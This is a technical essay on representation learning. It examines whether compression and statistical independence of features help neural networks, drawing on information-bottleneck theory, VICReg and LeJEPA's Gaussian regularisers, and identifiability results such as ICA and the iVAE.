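The theorem relies on I(z; x), which is almost uninformative about an ordinary network without noise. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, explain why for networks with strictly increasing activation functions such as tanh. If the inputs are continuous, I(z; x) is infinite. If they come from a finite data set, nearly any choice of weights gives each input its own feature vector, though the vectors may differ only in distant decimal places. I(z; x) then equals the entropy of the inputs throughout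 training. For 4,096 equally likely inputs that is 8.3 nats, whether or not the network has learned anything. The surplus in the theorem is as large as it could be, so the bound does not rule out any nuisance information.

In a well-known 2017 result, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first gain information about the label and then, in a longer second phase, lose information about the input. They estimated the information by sorting each feature's values into bins. Saxe and colleagues later found this compression in tanh networks but not in networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero. The ReLU networks still generalised well, as *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) recounts. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates depend on bin size and approach a constant 8.3 nats as the bins shrink.

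The usual reply is to add noise to the network. Achille and Soatto define a representation as a random function of the input, so their theorem is meaningful for networks that compute with noise. Goldfeld and colleagues built such networks by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden feature. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts these networks with those in earlier studies, where the noise or bins were only part of the measurement. A little noise barely affected performance. On handwritten digits, a noiseless network made about 50 errors and one with a noise level of 0.1 made 51, but a level of 0.5 raised the number to about 2,200.

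In these noisy networks, I(z; x) is finite and sometimes falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues traced the fall to clustering. As the features of images from the same class move closer together, the noise makes the images harder to tell apart. Noiseless networks form such clusters too, and the binned estimates had been tracking this clustering.

It is less clear that compression improves accuracy. In one small noisy network, two late layers compressed while the loss on test data was rising. Training the same network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal removed almost all the compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) still lists the causal link as doubtful, because networks can generalise well without clear compression and can compress while generalising poorly. Even so, *Learning is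 Forgetting* (2026) applies the compression view to the training of large language models.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to rebuild small patches of each layer's input from that layer's output in nine image classifiers. In seven of them, the share of variance recovered fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, excluding layers that process only one position at a time.

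The decoder recovered less of a layer's input when the input patches varied in more directions relative to the number of output channels, and this measure of compression predicted the loss well. Training had a less regular effect. Trained weights preserved more of the input than random weights in some architectures and less in others. These results fit the argument from bottlenecks better than the idea that training itself always compresses. They do not show whether the lost information concerned nuisances, because Spiridonov and colleagues measured recovery of the input as a whole.

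### From noisy weights to independent features

Achille and Soatto link compression to independence through I(w; D), the information that a network's weights w contain about its training set D. A network can lower its training loss by memorising labels, and every memorised label adds to I(w; D). They therefore add β I(w; D) to the cross-entropy, which gives a loss of the same form as the information bottleneck but applied to the weights. To control this information, they multiply each weight by random noise with mean 1. The larger the noise strength α, the less precisely a weight can store information.

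The same noise blurs the features. Consider a single linear layer z = Wx with separate noise on each weight. For a given image, the noise in one feature is independent of the noise in the others, and this gives the identity

I(z; x) + TC(z) = Σᵢ I(zᵢ; x).

The left-hand side contains the first two parts of a VAE's KL term. To calculate the right-hand side, Achille and Soatto assume that each feature is approximately Gaussian, which is reasonable if it sums many inputs. If the inputs are also uncorrelated and extreme values are not too common, each feature contributes about

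g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) nats.

This is 1.18 nats for α = 0.1 and 0.23 nats for α = 1. More noise in the weights lowers the sum of I(z; x) and TC. Neither term can be negative, so the upper limit on each falls too. The formula also requires inputs that average about zero. Inputs that are nearly constant carry almost no information, so for them g(α) is only an upper limit.

But the noise level fixes only the sum of TC and the features' information about the image. As with the KL penalty of a VAE, part of that sum is TC when the features are dependent. With α = 0.1, two features that measure unrelated Gaussian signals together have 2.35 nats of information about the image. If they measure the same signal, each with its own noise, 0.85 of the 2.35 nats are TC and only 1.50 are information about the image.

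Suppose the label depends on only one of the signals. The duplicated features carry 1.50 nats of information about that signal, while the independent pair carries 1.18, because two noisy readings give more information than one. The duplicates also carry less information about the image and none about the irrelevant signal. They are worse only in having a higher TC. So at a given level of noise, compression and invariance can favour features that are more dependent.

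Extending the result to deep networks causes a further difficulty. For a network with several layers, Achille and Soatto prove that

I(z_L; x) ≤ minₖ { dim(zₖ) [g(αₖ) + 1] },

where z_L is the last layer and αₖ is the noise in the weights that follow layer k. This limits the information about the image, and through the earlier theorem it limits nuisance information as well. TC is missing from the bound. A later layer cannot gain information about the image, but it can easily create dependence, for instance by copying a feature. The argument for invariance therefore extends to deep networks, while the argument for low TC covers only one linear layer.

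Most networks train without deliberate noise in their weights. For these networks, Achille and Soatto cite evidence that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, tends to find flat minima. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so the network could store its weights imprecisely without losing much accuracy. They prove that a flatter minimum lowers an upper limit on the information in the weights. They conclude that ordinary training favours invariant features with low total correlation, but their proof does not establish the claim about total correlation for deep networks.

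### Information Dropout

An earlier method put the penalty on TC directly into a classifier's training. Achille and Soatto (2016), in *Information Dropout*, started from the information bottleneck loss and added γ·TC(z). Both penalties depend on the distribution of the features over the whole data set, which is too hard to compute. They showed that setting γ = β removes the difficulty, because

I(z; x) + TC(z) = min over q of E[ KL( p(z|x) ‖ Πᵢ qᵢ(zᵢ) ) ],

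where each qᵢ is a distribution for a single feature. A designer can therefore compare the features with an independent prior, as in a VAE, and never calculate TC.

After proving this, Achille and Soatto assume that the features are independent and drop the TC term. The result justifies using an independent prior, but the trained features can still depend on one another. Achille and Soatto also fix the form of the prior in advance. Each feature is multiplied by random noise, and the network sets the strength of the noise for each image. With ReLU activations, the penalty on an active feature is then −log α(x) plus a constant, where α(x) now measures the spread of the noise. As in a VAE, the penalty is therefore the same for two copies of one feature as for two unrelated features with the same noise.

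The method reduced nuisance information. Achille and Soatto pasted handwritten digits over photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and trained a network to classify the photographs. As β rose, a second network identified the digits from the features less accurately, while classification of the photographs improved. In ordinary tests on digits and photographs, the method matched or outperformed standard dropout, especially in small networks.

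### Random labels and cluttered digits

The main experiments in the later work concern memorisation. If an image has a random label from ten classes, a network can predict the label only by storing it. Storing it lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and adds at least as much information to the weights, with a penalty of β per nat. A network should therefore memorise random labels when β is below 1 and ignore them when β is above 1.

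Achille and Soatto trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and found a sharp change close to β = 1 for training sets of different sizes. Two other architectures changed at similar values. With real labels, the network could fit the data without much overfitting across a wide range of values above 1, because the regularities in real labels take a limited amount of information to store. In another test, completely random labels required about 3 nats more per image than real ones, close to the predicted 2.30. The theory succeeded here even though the experiments could use only an upper limit on the information in the weights.

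To test invariance, Achille and Soatto placed ten small squares at random on each image of a handwritten digit. The digit was the label and the position of the squares was the nuisance. They trained classifiers with different values of β and used a discriminator to estimate how much information the features contained about the squares, much as FactorVAE uses one to estimate TC. As they reduced the information in the weights, the estimated information about the squares fell, while the information about the digit stayed constant. The theory predicts this, although the estimator is not guaranteed to be accurate.

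These experiments test memorisation and invariance, but not whether lower TC raises accuracy, because none of them measured TC. Achille and Soatto measured it for Information Dropout, in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a quarter of its usual filters. As β increased, TC and the test error fell together, until β became so large that useful information was lost and the error rose steeply. But β limits all the information in the features, and they attribute the lower error to reduced overfitting, so the error could have fallen even if TC had no effect on it. Isolating the effect of TC would require comparing networks that differ in TC but hold the same amount of information about the image and the label.

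## The case for independent features when the task is unknown

Unlike a classifier trained for one known task, many vision models learn their features before anyone has chosen a task. Later users keep those features fixed and train a small model on them, called a probe, to predict the label they care about. This gives a new argument for independence. If all tasks are equally likely, no direction in the features should be harder to use than the rest, and no feature should waste space by repeating another.

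### Pulling views together without collapse

Self-supervised learning uses images without labels. For each image, the training program makes two or more altered copies, called views, by cropping, blurring or recolouring it. An encoder turns each view into features, and the loss is lower when views of the same image have similar features. The features should then keep what the views share and lose what the alterations changed.

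On its own, this loss can be minimized by an encoder that outputs the same numbers for every image, since the features of all the views are then identical. This failure is called collapse. In a milder form, the features still vary, but only in a few directions. Some methods prevent collapse by pushing the features of different images apart, and others by training the encoder to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. Two methods from 2021, Barlow Twins and VICReg, constrain the correlations between features instead.

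Both methods put a second network, the projector, after the encoder and apply the loss to its outputs, which are called embeddings. Users throw the projector away after training. VICReg adds this penalty to the loss that pulls views together:

Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √Cov(z)ⱼⱼ) + α Σⱼ≠ₖ Cov(z)ⱼₖ².

The first sum penalises any feature whose standard deviation is below 1, which rules out constant features. The second penalises covariance between features, which stops the network from repeating one useful feature many times. Barlow Twins, named after Horace Barlow, computes the correlation between every feature of one view and every feature of the other. It pushes each feature's correlation with itself across the two views towards 1 and all other correlations towards 0.

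### From decorrelation to pairwise independence

Uncorrelated features can still be dependent, but penalizing covariance at the output of a nonlinear projector can reduce dependence, as well as correlation, among the features that enter it. Mialon, Balestriero and LeCun (2022) studied this effect in *Variance Covariance Regularization Enforces Pairwise Independence in Self-Supervised Representations*. They used the fact that two variables are independent if and only if no function of one correlates with any function of the other. Their measure of dependence, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, sums the squared covariances between many nonlinear functions of the two variables. With a rich enough set of functions, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

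In the earlier example, z₁ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and z₂ is its square, so their covariance is already zero and penalizing it has no effect. If a projector applies ReLU to z₁, the result is 1 when z₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. The covariance of this result with z₂ is 1/3 − (1/3)(2/3) = 1/9, so a covariance penalty on the projector's outputs pushes the encoder to remove the dependence between z₁ and z₂.

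Mialon and colleagues conclude that a wide projector with random weights and several nonlinear layers makes the encoder's features pairwise independent, while a random linear projector only decorrelates them. Their proof works backwards through the projector one layer at a time. Its weak point is that it treats each linear layer as a rotation and assumes that rotation preserves independence, which is not true in general. For example, two independent uniform features fill a square, but rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of one feature forces the other towards zero.

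The theorem also doesn't cover learned projectors, which people normally use. In experiments with VICReg, random projectors generally left less pairwise dependence than learned ones. Mialon and colleagues conjecture that a wide learned projector stays close enough to its random starting weights to have a similar effect. Even then, the result would be only pairwise independence, and the XOR triple is pairwise independent but has a total correlation (TC) of 1 bit.

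### What a linear probe needs

Barlow Twins and VICReg use decorrelation mainly to prevent collapse. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) instead asked which distribution of embeddings is best for a probe when the task is unknown. They concluded that it is an isotropic Gaussian. Its features all have the same variance and are independent, so their TC is zero. The method is named after joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), networks that learn by predicting the embedding of one view from that of another.

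The argument begins with linear probes. Suppose the label is a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ², and a user fits the weights by least squares to N examples. Let λ₁, …, λ_K be the eigenvalues of the features' covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions. The total variance of the fitted weights is then

(σ²/N) Σₖ 1/λₖ.

If the eigenvalues add up to a fixed total, the sum of their inverses is lowest when they are equal. Eigenvalues of (1, 1) give 1 + 1 = 2. Eigenvalues of (1.8, 0.2) have the same total but give 0.56 + 5, about 5.6, so the weights vary almost three times as much from one training set to the next. Balestriero and LeCun illustrate this by repeatedly fitting a classifier to 100 points. Its boundary moves much more when the features have unequal variances.

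A second lemma concerns ridge regression, which penalises large weights and so shrinks them towards zero. A penalty of strength r per example removes a fraction r/(λₖ + r) of the true weight along a direction with eigenvalue λₖ. With r = 0.1 and eigenvalues of (1, 1), every task loses 9% of its true weight. With (1.8, 0.2), a task that depends on the weak direction loses 33%, while one that depends on the strong direction loses 5%. Unequal eigenvalues therefore increase the shrinkage for the worst-affected task, although they reduce it for some others.

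Neither lemma requires independence. Two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have covariance eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, as do two independent features with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. The total variance of the weights is therefore the same for both pairs, although if the features are Gaussian, the first pair has a TC of 0.51 nats and the second has a TC of zero. The XOR triple, rescaled to variance 1, has three eigenvalues of 1, which gives the lowest possible total variance of the weights despite a TC of 1 bit. Equal variances and zero correlations are enough for these linear results, and VICReg already encourages both.

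The variance lemma also covers only the weights. The weight along a direction with a small eigenvalue is unreliable, but the features vary little in that direction, so the error has little effect on predictions. Averaged over the training inputs, the variance of the least-squares predictions is σ²K/N whatever the eigenvalues are, provided none is zero. Unequal eigenvalues harm predictions if new inputs vary more along the weak direction than the training inputs did, or if a ridge penalty shrinks a weight that the task depends on.

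### Why the theory asks for a Gaussian

The case for a Gaussian, and for full independence, comes from nonlinear probes. One kind predicts a new point's label by averaging the labels of all training points within a fixed radius. If the training points are denser on one side, the average gives that side more weight. The resulting bias depends on how steeply the label and the log-density change in the same direction. The bias also has a term that depends only on the curvature of the label function.

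Balestriero and LeCun assume that the label's slope varies across tasks and favours no direction. For a small radius, the part of the expected squared bias that depends on the features' distribution p is then proportional to

J(p) = E[ ‖∇ log p(z)‖² ],

which is known as the Fisher information. For a given covariance matrix, J is at least Σₖ 1/λₖ, and it reaches this value only if the features are Gaussian. Making the eigenvalues equal then lowers the sum as before. The isotropic Gaussian is therefore the only distribution that minimises J for a fixed total variance.

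If each feature's distribution is fixed, J is lowest when the features are independent. This is because the slope of one feature's log-density is the average of the joint log-density's slope over the other features, and averaging cannot increase the mean square. The exact shape of the distribution may matter much less than independence. Two independent features with variance 1 and a logistic distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails, have J = 2.19, only 10% above the Gaussian minimum of 2.

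A related theorem covers kernel probes, which average labels with more weight on nearby points. For the worst task among those with limited slope and curvature, it proves only that the isotropic Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the bias. Balestriero and LeCun describe the isotropic Gaussian as minimising worst-case risk across tasks, a stronger claim than their nonlinear results support. The theory also assumes that the features contain what the task needs. Pure Gaussian noise has the ideal distribution but carries no information about the input, so the loss that pulls views together has to supply the useful content.

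### The SIGReg penalty

LeJEPA pushes embeddings towards the isotropic Gaussian with a penalty called sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg). For one view of each image in a batch of N, SIGReg works as follows.

1. Draw random directions a of length 1. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024 of them.
2. Project all N embeddings onto each direction, which gives one list of N numbers per direction.
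3. For each list, compute the empirical characteristic function, φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t aᵀzₙ). For a standard Gaussian, the corresponding function is exp(−t²/2).
4. Square the distance between the two functions, give small values of t more weight, add up the result from t = −5 to t = 5, and multiply by N. Statisticians call this the Epps-Pulley test.
5. Average over the directions, and draw new ones at the next training step.

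The method relies on a theorem that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if and only if its projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian. Suppose z₁ is a standard Gaussian and z₂ equals z₁ or −z₁, depending on a coin toss, so the points form an X. Each feature alone is a standard Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, so VICReg's penalty is zero. But the projection (z₁ + z₂)/√2 is exactly zero half the time, which SIGReg can detect. Balestriero and LeCun put such an X in two of 1,024 dimensions, and minimising SIGReg with ten new directions at each step removed it. If step 4 compared only means and standard deviations, LeJEPA would turn into VICReg as the number of directions grew.

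SIGReg also resembles part of a VAE's loss. *Var-JEPA* (2026) compares it to the KL term without the penalty on information about the image, which leaves TC and each feature's divergence from the prior. An encoder trained with SIGReg does not sample its features, so there is no gap between sampled and mean features.

The full loss adds to SIGReg the squared distance between each view's embedding and the average embedding of the image's larger crops. A single parameter balances the two terms, and the recommended setting gives SIGReg 5% of the total weight. Training does not require a slowly changing copy of the encoder.

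On ImageNet-1k, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, linear probes on LeJEPA's frozen features reached 79% accuracy with the vision transformer ViT-H. The smaller ViT-L reached 77.1%, and a large convolutional network reached 78.5%. On a ten-class subset, about 50 architectures all scored between 91.5% and 95%.

Balestriero and LeCun also compared LeJEPA's features with those of an earlier JEPA on eight other data sets. The earlier model had twice as many parameters and was trained for three times as many epochs. With all the labels, LeJEPA's ViT-L had an average accuracy of 79.5%, and the earlier model 78.5%. With one labelled example per class, LeJEPA was slightly behind, at 29.6% to 30.2%. These results show that the recipe is practical, but not how much independence contributes, because the two methods differ in much more than the distribution of their features.

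### When tasks have structure

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, object that the linear-probe argument for equal variances is based on the worst possible task. They argue that natural tasks have structure and can benefit from unequal variances. In the ridge example, the weight for a label that depends on the strong direction shrinks by 5%, compared with 9% under equal variances. If most labels people care about depend on strong directions, equal variances give up some accuracy on common tasks to protect accuracy on rare ones.

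In *MM-LeJEPA*, Bai, Gong and colleagues (2026) work out which target distribution is best when something is known about the tasks. They study video with sound, using one encoder for the pictures and another for the audio. A dog's bark can be both seen and heard, so a task about barking can use both sets of features, while the colour of the dog's collar is only in the pictures. They keep LeJEPA's criterion but give more weight to the directions that tasks tend to use. The best target is then a Gaussian in which audio and video features are correlated.

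Suppose there is one audio feature and one video feature, and the label's slopes with respect to them have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks. Independent features then give a weighted J of 2, while features with the optimal correlation of 0.5 give 1.6. Independence is best in this theory because the theory assumes no knowledge of the task, and even partial knowledge can make some dependence better. In practice, it is difficult to find out how the tasks are distributed. Bai and colleagues tune the correlation, since nobody knows the right value before training.

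### Whether SIGReg reaches its target

Das and Chaudhari also found that SIGReg enforces its target weakly. They confined batches of 256 embeddings to a random subspace of a 64-dimensional space and adjusted them to minimize SIGReg. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions, and 90% of those confined to 32, passed as isotropic Gaussians at the usual 5% level. Using larger batches helped, but using more directions did not.

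The reason is sampling error. If Gaussian embeddings vary in only 48 of 64 dimensions, their variance along a random direction typically differs from 1 by about 0.10. The measured variance of 256 draws from a true standard Gaussian also typically differs from 1, by 0.09, so the two are hard to tell apart. SIGReg is still slightly higher on average for the collapsed embeddings, so training pushes against collapse, but only weakly.

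Trained encoders show the same weakness. Das and Chaudhari measured the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ², which equals the number of dimensions when all eigenvalues are equal. For eigenvalues of (1.8, 0.2), it is 1.2 instead of 2. For an encoder trained with SIGReg on small images, the ratio was 22.6 out of a possible 64 after 40 epochs and rose to 40 after 200 epochs. LeJEPA's accuracy therefore does not show how well perfectly isotropic features would perform.

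### Length and direction

The last objection concerns a conflict inside the loss. An embedding is a vector with a length and a direction, and in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari show that pulling views together works against this. If all views of image i have the same length ρᵢ, the part of the loss that pulls them together is proportional to

Σᵢ ρᵢ² Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ measures how widely the directions of the image's views are scattered. Take two images with D = 0.1 and D = 0.4, and suppose their embeddings must have lengths 1 and 2 in some order. Giving the shorter length to the more scattered image makes the sum 0.8, and the other order makes it 1.7. Ambiguous images, whose views disagree more, should therefore get shorter embeddings. Since such images tend to lie in directions between classes, length comes to depend on direction. LeJEPA's trained encoders show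 this pattern.

Das and Chaudhari built a new regulariser to test whether the dependence is harmful. One part matches the lengths to those of an isotropic Gaussian, and another matches the angles between images to those of uniformly random directions. An optional third part penalises dependence between length and direction. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

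| Regulariser | Linear probe accuracy | Measured dependence between length and direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Lengths and angles, with the independence penalty | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Lengths and angles only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

The second and third rows make the cleanest comparison, because only the independence penalty separates them. Removing it raised accuracy by one percentage point.

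But the penalty tests only whether an embedding's length is independent of its direction, not whether its features are independent of one another. The two are related, because an embedding with independent standard Gaussian features also has independent length and direction. The comparison is therefore evidence against the full isotropic Gaussian as a target, but it does not measure the effect of lowering TC. The probes also use features from inside the encoder, before the projector, while the regularisers act on the projector's outputs.

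The result doesn't count against decorrelation either. In 256 dimensions, embeddings that exactly match the target lengths and angles have variances between 0.88 and 1.12 in every direction, no matter how length and direction depend on each other. In the experiment on small images, the version without the independence penalty had a participation ratio of about 50, compared with 40 for SIGReg, so it came closer to the equal variances that the linear lemmas support.

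Das and Chaudhari turned this version into a method called PolarReg, which moves each embedding towards a target length and direction. On ImageNet-1k, a ViT-L trained for 100 epochs reached 77.2% accuracy with PolarReg and 75.6% with LeJEPA. After 400 epochs PolarReg reached 78.8%, although an older method, iBOT, had reached 79.8% with a smaller network. An embedding's length can also serve as a measure of confidence. For a smaller PolarReg network, the probe's accuracy was 76.7% on all the test images but 91.8% on the tenth with the longest embeddings.

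### Recovering Gaussian factors up to a rotation

In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) defend the method on different grounds. They assume that independent Gaussian factors z generate the images and that a second view has slightly different factors, z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise. They prove that if the embedding has as many features as there are factors, the best encoder recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

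The proof splits each feature into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. Between the two views, the linear part has a correlation of ρ, the quadratic part ρ², and the cubic part ρ³. With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9, while one whose variance is half linear and half quadratic has a correlation of 0.855. Training the features of the two views to agree therefore favours linear features.

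This proof needs the features only to be uncorrelated and to have equal variances. Linear functions of Gaussian factors are also Gaussian, so features that meet those conditions are independent. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) cites supporting experiments by Klindt and colleagues, in which SIGReg, VICReg and a contrastive loss all recovered Gaussian factors almost perfectly, and SIGReg's stricter requirement gave no clear advantage. Within the class of models that Klindt and colleagues consider, the guarantee holds only if the factors are Gaussian.

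Because of the remaining rotation, independent features may not be individually meaningful. An isotropic Gaussian has independent coordinates in every rotated basis. *DSReg* (2026) points out that no criterion based only on the features' distribution can therefore detect such a rotation, even though it mixes the factors. If position p and colour c are independent standard Gaussians, then (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2 are too. A linear probe can predict position equally well from either pair, because it can recombine the features, but neither feature in the second pair tracks position or colour alone.

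## The objection that independence does not pick out the true factors

If position p and colour c are independent standard Gaussians, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2, which mix the two factors but still have a total correlation (TC) of zero. A decoder can undo the rotation before it draws the image, so the reconstructions are just as good. TC and reconstruction error therefore cannot distinguish p and c from the mixed pair.

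How far this objection reaches depends on the distribution of the factors and on how they combine to form the data.

### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of when one can recover independent sources from mixtures of them. In the standard example, two people talk at once and two microphones each record a different weighted sum of the voices. Comon proved in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, independence is enough to recover the sources, apart from their order and scale.

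For example, the joint distribution of two independent uniform sources fills a square. Rotating it by 45 degrees raises the TC from zero to 1 − ln 2, or about 0.31 nats. The TC returns to zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, where the sources are at most swapped or flipped in sign, so searching for the rotation with the lowest TC finds them. This search fails for Gaussian sources because their joint distribution is circular, so every rotation gives the same TC.

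The guarantee no longer holds when the mixing can be nonlinear. In 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to make independent features out of almost any continuous data. With the two microphones, the first feature can be the percentile of microphone 1's current value, and the second can be the percentile of microphone 2's value among all the moments when microphone 1 had that same value. The second feature is uniformly distributed for every value of the first, so the two are independent. But the first feature is still a rescaled version of microphone 1, which contains both voices. Starting from microphone 2 gives a different independent pair that also fails to separate the voices.

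### The impossibility theorem

Deep networks can learn nonlinear maps of this kind, so the nonlinear case is the one that matters for autoencoders. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) made the problem more explicit. From any two or more independent, continuous factors, they built new ones that have the same joint distribution but mix all the originals.

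1. Replace each factor by its percentile, written as a number from 0 to 1. The results are independent and uniform.
2. Apply the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative distribution function to each one. The results are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix A (a rotation or reflection) that has no zero entries. The results are still independent standard Gaussians, but each now depends on every factor.
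4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, so that each new factor has the same distribution as the original in its place.

If g stands for step 1 and h for step 2, the whole map is

f(z) = g⁻¹( h⁻¹( A h( g(z) ) ) ).

In one example, position and size are each uniform between 0 and 1, and A is a 45-degree rotation. When both factors are 0.5, both new factors are also 0.5. If the object then moves to position 0.9 and its size stays the same, step 2 gives 1.28 and 0, step 3 gives 0.91 and 0.91, and step 4 gives 0.82 and 0.82. The change in position alone has changed both new factors. Rotating the original factors directly would turn their square distribution into a diamond, which a test of independence could detect. The output of f is still uniform on the square, so no such test can detect the mixing.

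The true factors could be z, or they could be f(z), with an image-generating process that first inverts f. Both cases produce the same distribution of images, so a method that uses only images must give the same features in both. Those features cannot be disentangled with respect to both z and f(z). Infinitely many matrices A are suitable, so there are infinitely many such alternatives, and more data, a lower TC or a better reconstruction would not help to choose between them.

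The theorem shows that no unsupervised method can recover the factors for every possible generative process, but a method may still succeed on data with a particular structure. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires assumptions about both the model and the data: the method must favour one of the equivalent solutions, and that solution must be the true one for the data. Their proof covers independent factors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) shows that the problem remains when the factors can be dependent, because it affects any model with a single fixed prior over its features.

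### Why VAEs find some factors anyway

Variational autoencoders (VAEs) have found recognisable factors in dSprites and similar data, which is odd if independence cannot determine the axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, traced this result to the noise in the encoder. The usual prior, a standard Gaussian, is unchanged by rotation. If the encoder could add noise of any shape, one could rotate the features, undo the rotation in the decoder and leave the training objective unchanged. But ordinary VAEs add noise to each feature separately, probably for convenience, and this breaks the symmetry.

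Rolínek and colleagues give an example with two features and a linear decoder. Noise of variance σ₁² in the first feature adds 50σ₁² to the squared reconstruction error, and noise of variance σ₂² in the second adds 3σ₂². When the noise is small, the KL penalty depends on it almost entirely through the product σ₁²σ₂². If that product is fixed at 0.0001, the error is lowest when the first feature, which matters more, is also more precise. The variances are then about 0.0024 and 0.041, and the error is 0.245. If the encoder rotates the features by 45 degrees, the coefficients 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5. Both features now matter about equally, so making one more precise than the other reduces the error little, and the lowest possible error is 0.524. The KL penalty is the same but the error is more than twice as high, so training favours the original axes.

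In general, the error is lowest when small changes in different features alter the pixels in perpendicular directions. Rolínek and colleagues prove this for a simplified version of the training problem. Near each image, the VAE then behaves much like principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data along perpendicular directions ordered by variance.

When its encoder was allowed to add correlated noise, a beta-VAE's mean disentanglement score on dSprites fell from 0.33 to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The usual restriction to independent noise therefore seems to account for much of the alignment that people had credited to the objective. But this restriction does not always align the latents with the true factors. If two factors change the pixels equally strongly and in orthogonal directions, as horizontal and vertical shifts of a round spot do, rotating the latent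 axes that encode them leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so the restriction does not favor the true factors over a rotated pair.

### Random seeds and the choice of objective

Locatello and colleagues also measured how reliable the methods were. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six objectives, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven data sets. All the models had the same architecture and number of features. On average, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%.

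By these figures, the seed mattered slightly more than the objective, and the seed and penalty strength together mattered much more. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one. We would expect this if the objectives leave the choice of axes largely open, though seeds could also matter because some runs get stuck in bad solutions. Some of the spread may also come from the scores. In the longer version of the study, Locatello and colleagues show two models of 3D Shapes that look about equally disentangled. On one score, the first model gets 0.66 and the second 0.33, but on another the first gets 0.77 and the second 0.94.

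The variation would be less of a problem if users could pick out the good runs, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to do so without labels. Reconstruction error, the KL term and estimated TC were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores. Choosing an objective and penalty strength on a data set with known factors and reusing them on another also helped little. The chosen settings did at least as well as a randomly selected model 59% of the time by the same score, and 55% of the time when the score changed too.

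### Recovery with an extra observed variable

Researchers have mostly replied to the theorem by accepting it and adding an assumption. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each image comes with another observation u, such as a class label or the time of recording, and that the factors are independent once u is known. Their method, the identifiable VAE (iVAE), replaces the fixed prior p(z) with a prior p(z|u) that changes with u.

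This helps with the two Gaussian factors if, for example, u is one of three recording sessions. In the first session both factors have variance 1. In the second their variances are 4 and 1, and in the third they are 1 and 4. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees leaves them independent in the first session. In the second, the rotated features have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and variances of 2.5, so their correlation is 0.6. Of the two sets of features, only the true factors are independent within every session.

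The theorem excludes curved mixing as well as rotations. A simple version assumes no noise in the images and n factors that are Gaussian with mean zero in every session, with variances σᵢ²(u). Write λᵢ(u) = −1/(2σᵢ²(u)). The log-density of an image x in session u is then

Σᵢ λᵢ(u) zᵢ² + a(x) + b(u),

where a(x) accounts for how the generator stretches space and b(u) is a normalising term. Suppose a second model of the same form, with features z̃, fits the images equally well in every session. The proof goes as follows.

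1. Set the two log-densities equal for session u, do the same for a reference session u₀, and subtract. The terms in a(x) cancel because they do not depend on the session. This leaves Σᵢ [λᵢ(u) − λᵢ(u₀)] zᵢ² = Σᵢ [λ̃ᵢ(u) − λ̃ᵢ(u₀)] z̃ᵢ² + constant.
2. Repeat this for n sessions besides the reference. If the variances change in sufficiently different ways, the matrix of differences on the left is invertible. Each squared factor is then a linear function of the squared features. With two factors, z₁² = A₁₁z̃₁² + A₁₂z̃₂² + constant.
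3. The left-hand side of that equation has zero slope wherever z₁ = 0, which is a whole curve in the plane of the learned features. If A₁₁ and A₁₂ were both nonzero, the right-hand side would have zero slope only at the single point z̃₁ = z̃₂ = 0. One of them must therefore be zero, so z₁ depends on only one learned feature.

The same argument applies to z₂. The model recovers the factors except for their order, signs and scales. In the three sessions above, the matrix of differences has 3/8 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it is invertible.

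The full theorem allows noise in the images and many other distributions. For most of these distributions, it guarantees that each factor can be recovered up to order and a one-to-one transformation. An exception is Gaussian factors whose means change with u while their variances stay fixed. Rotated features are then independent in every session, so independence again cannot distinguish them from the true factors.

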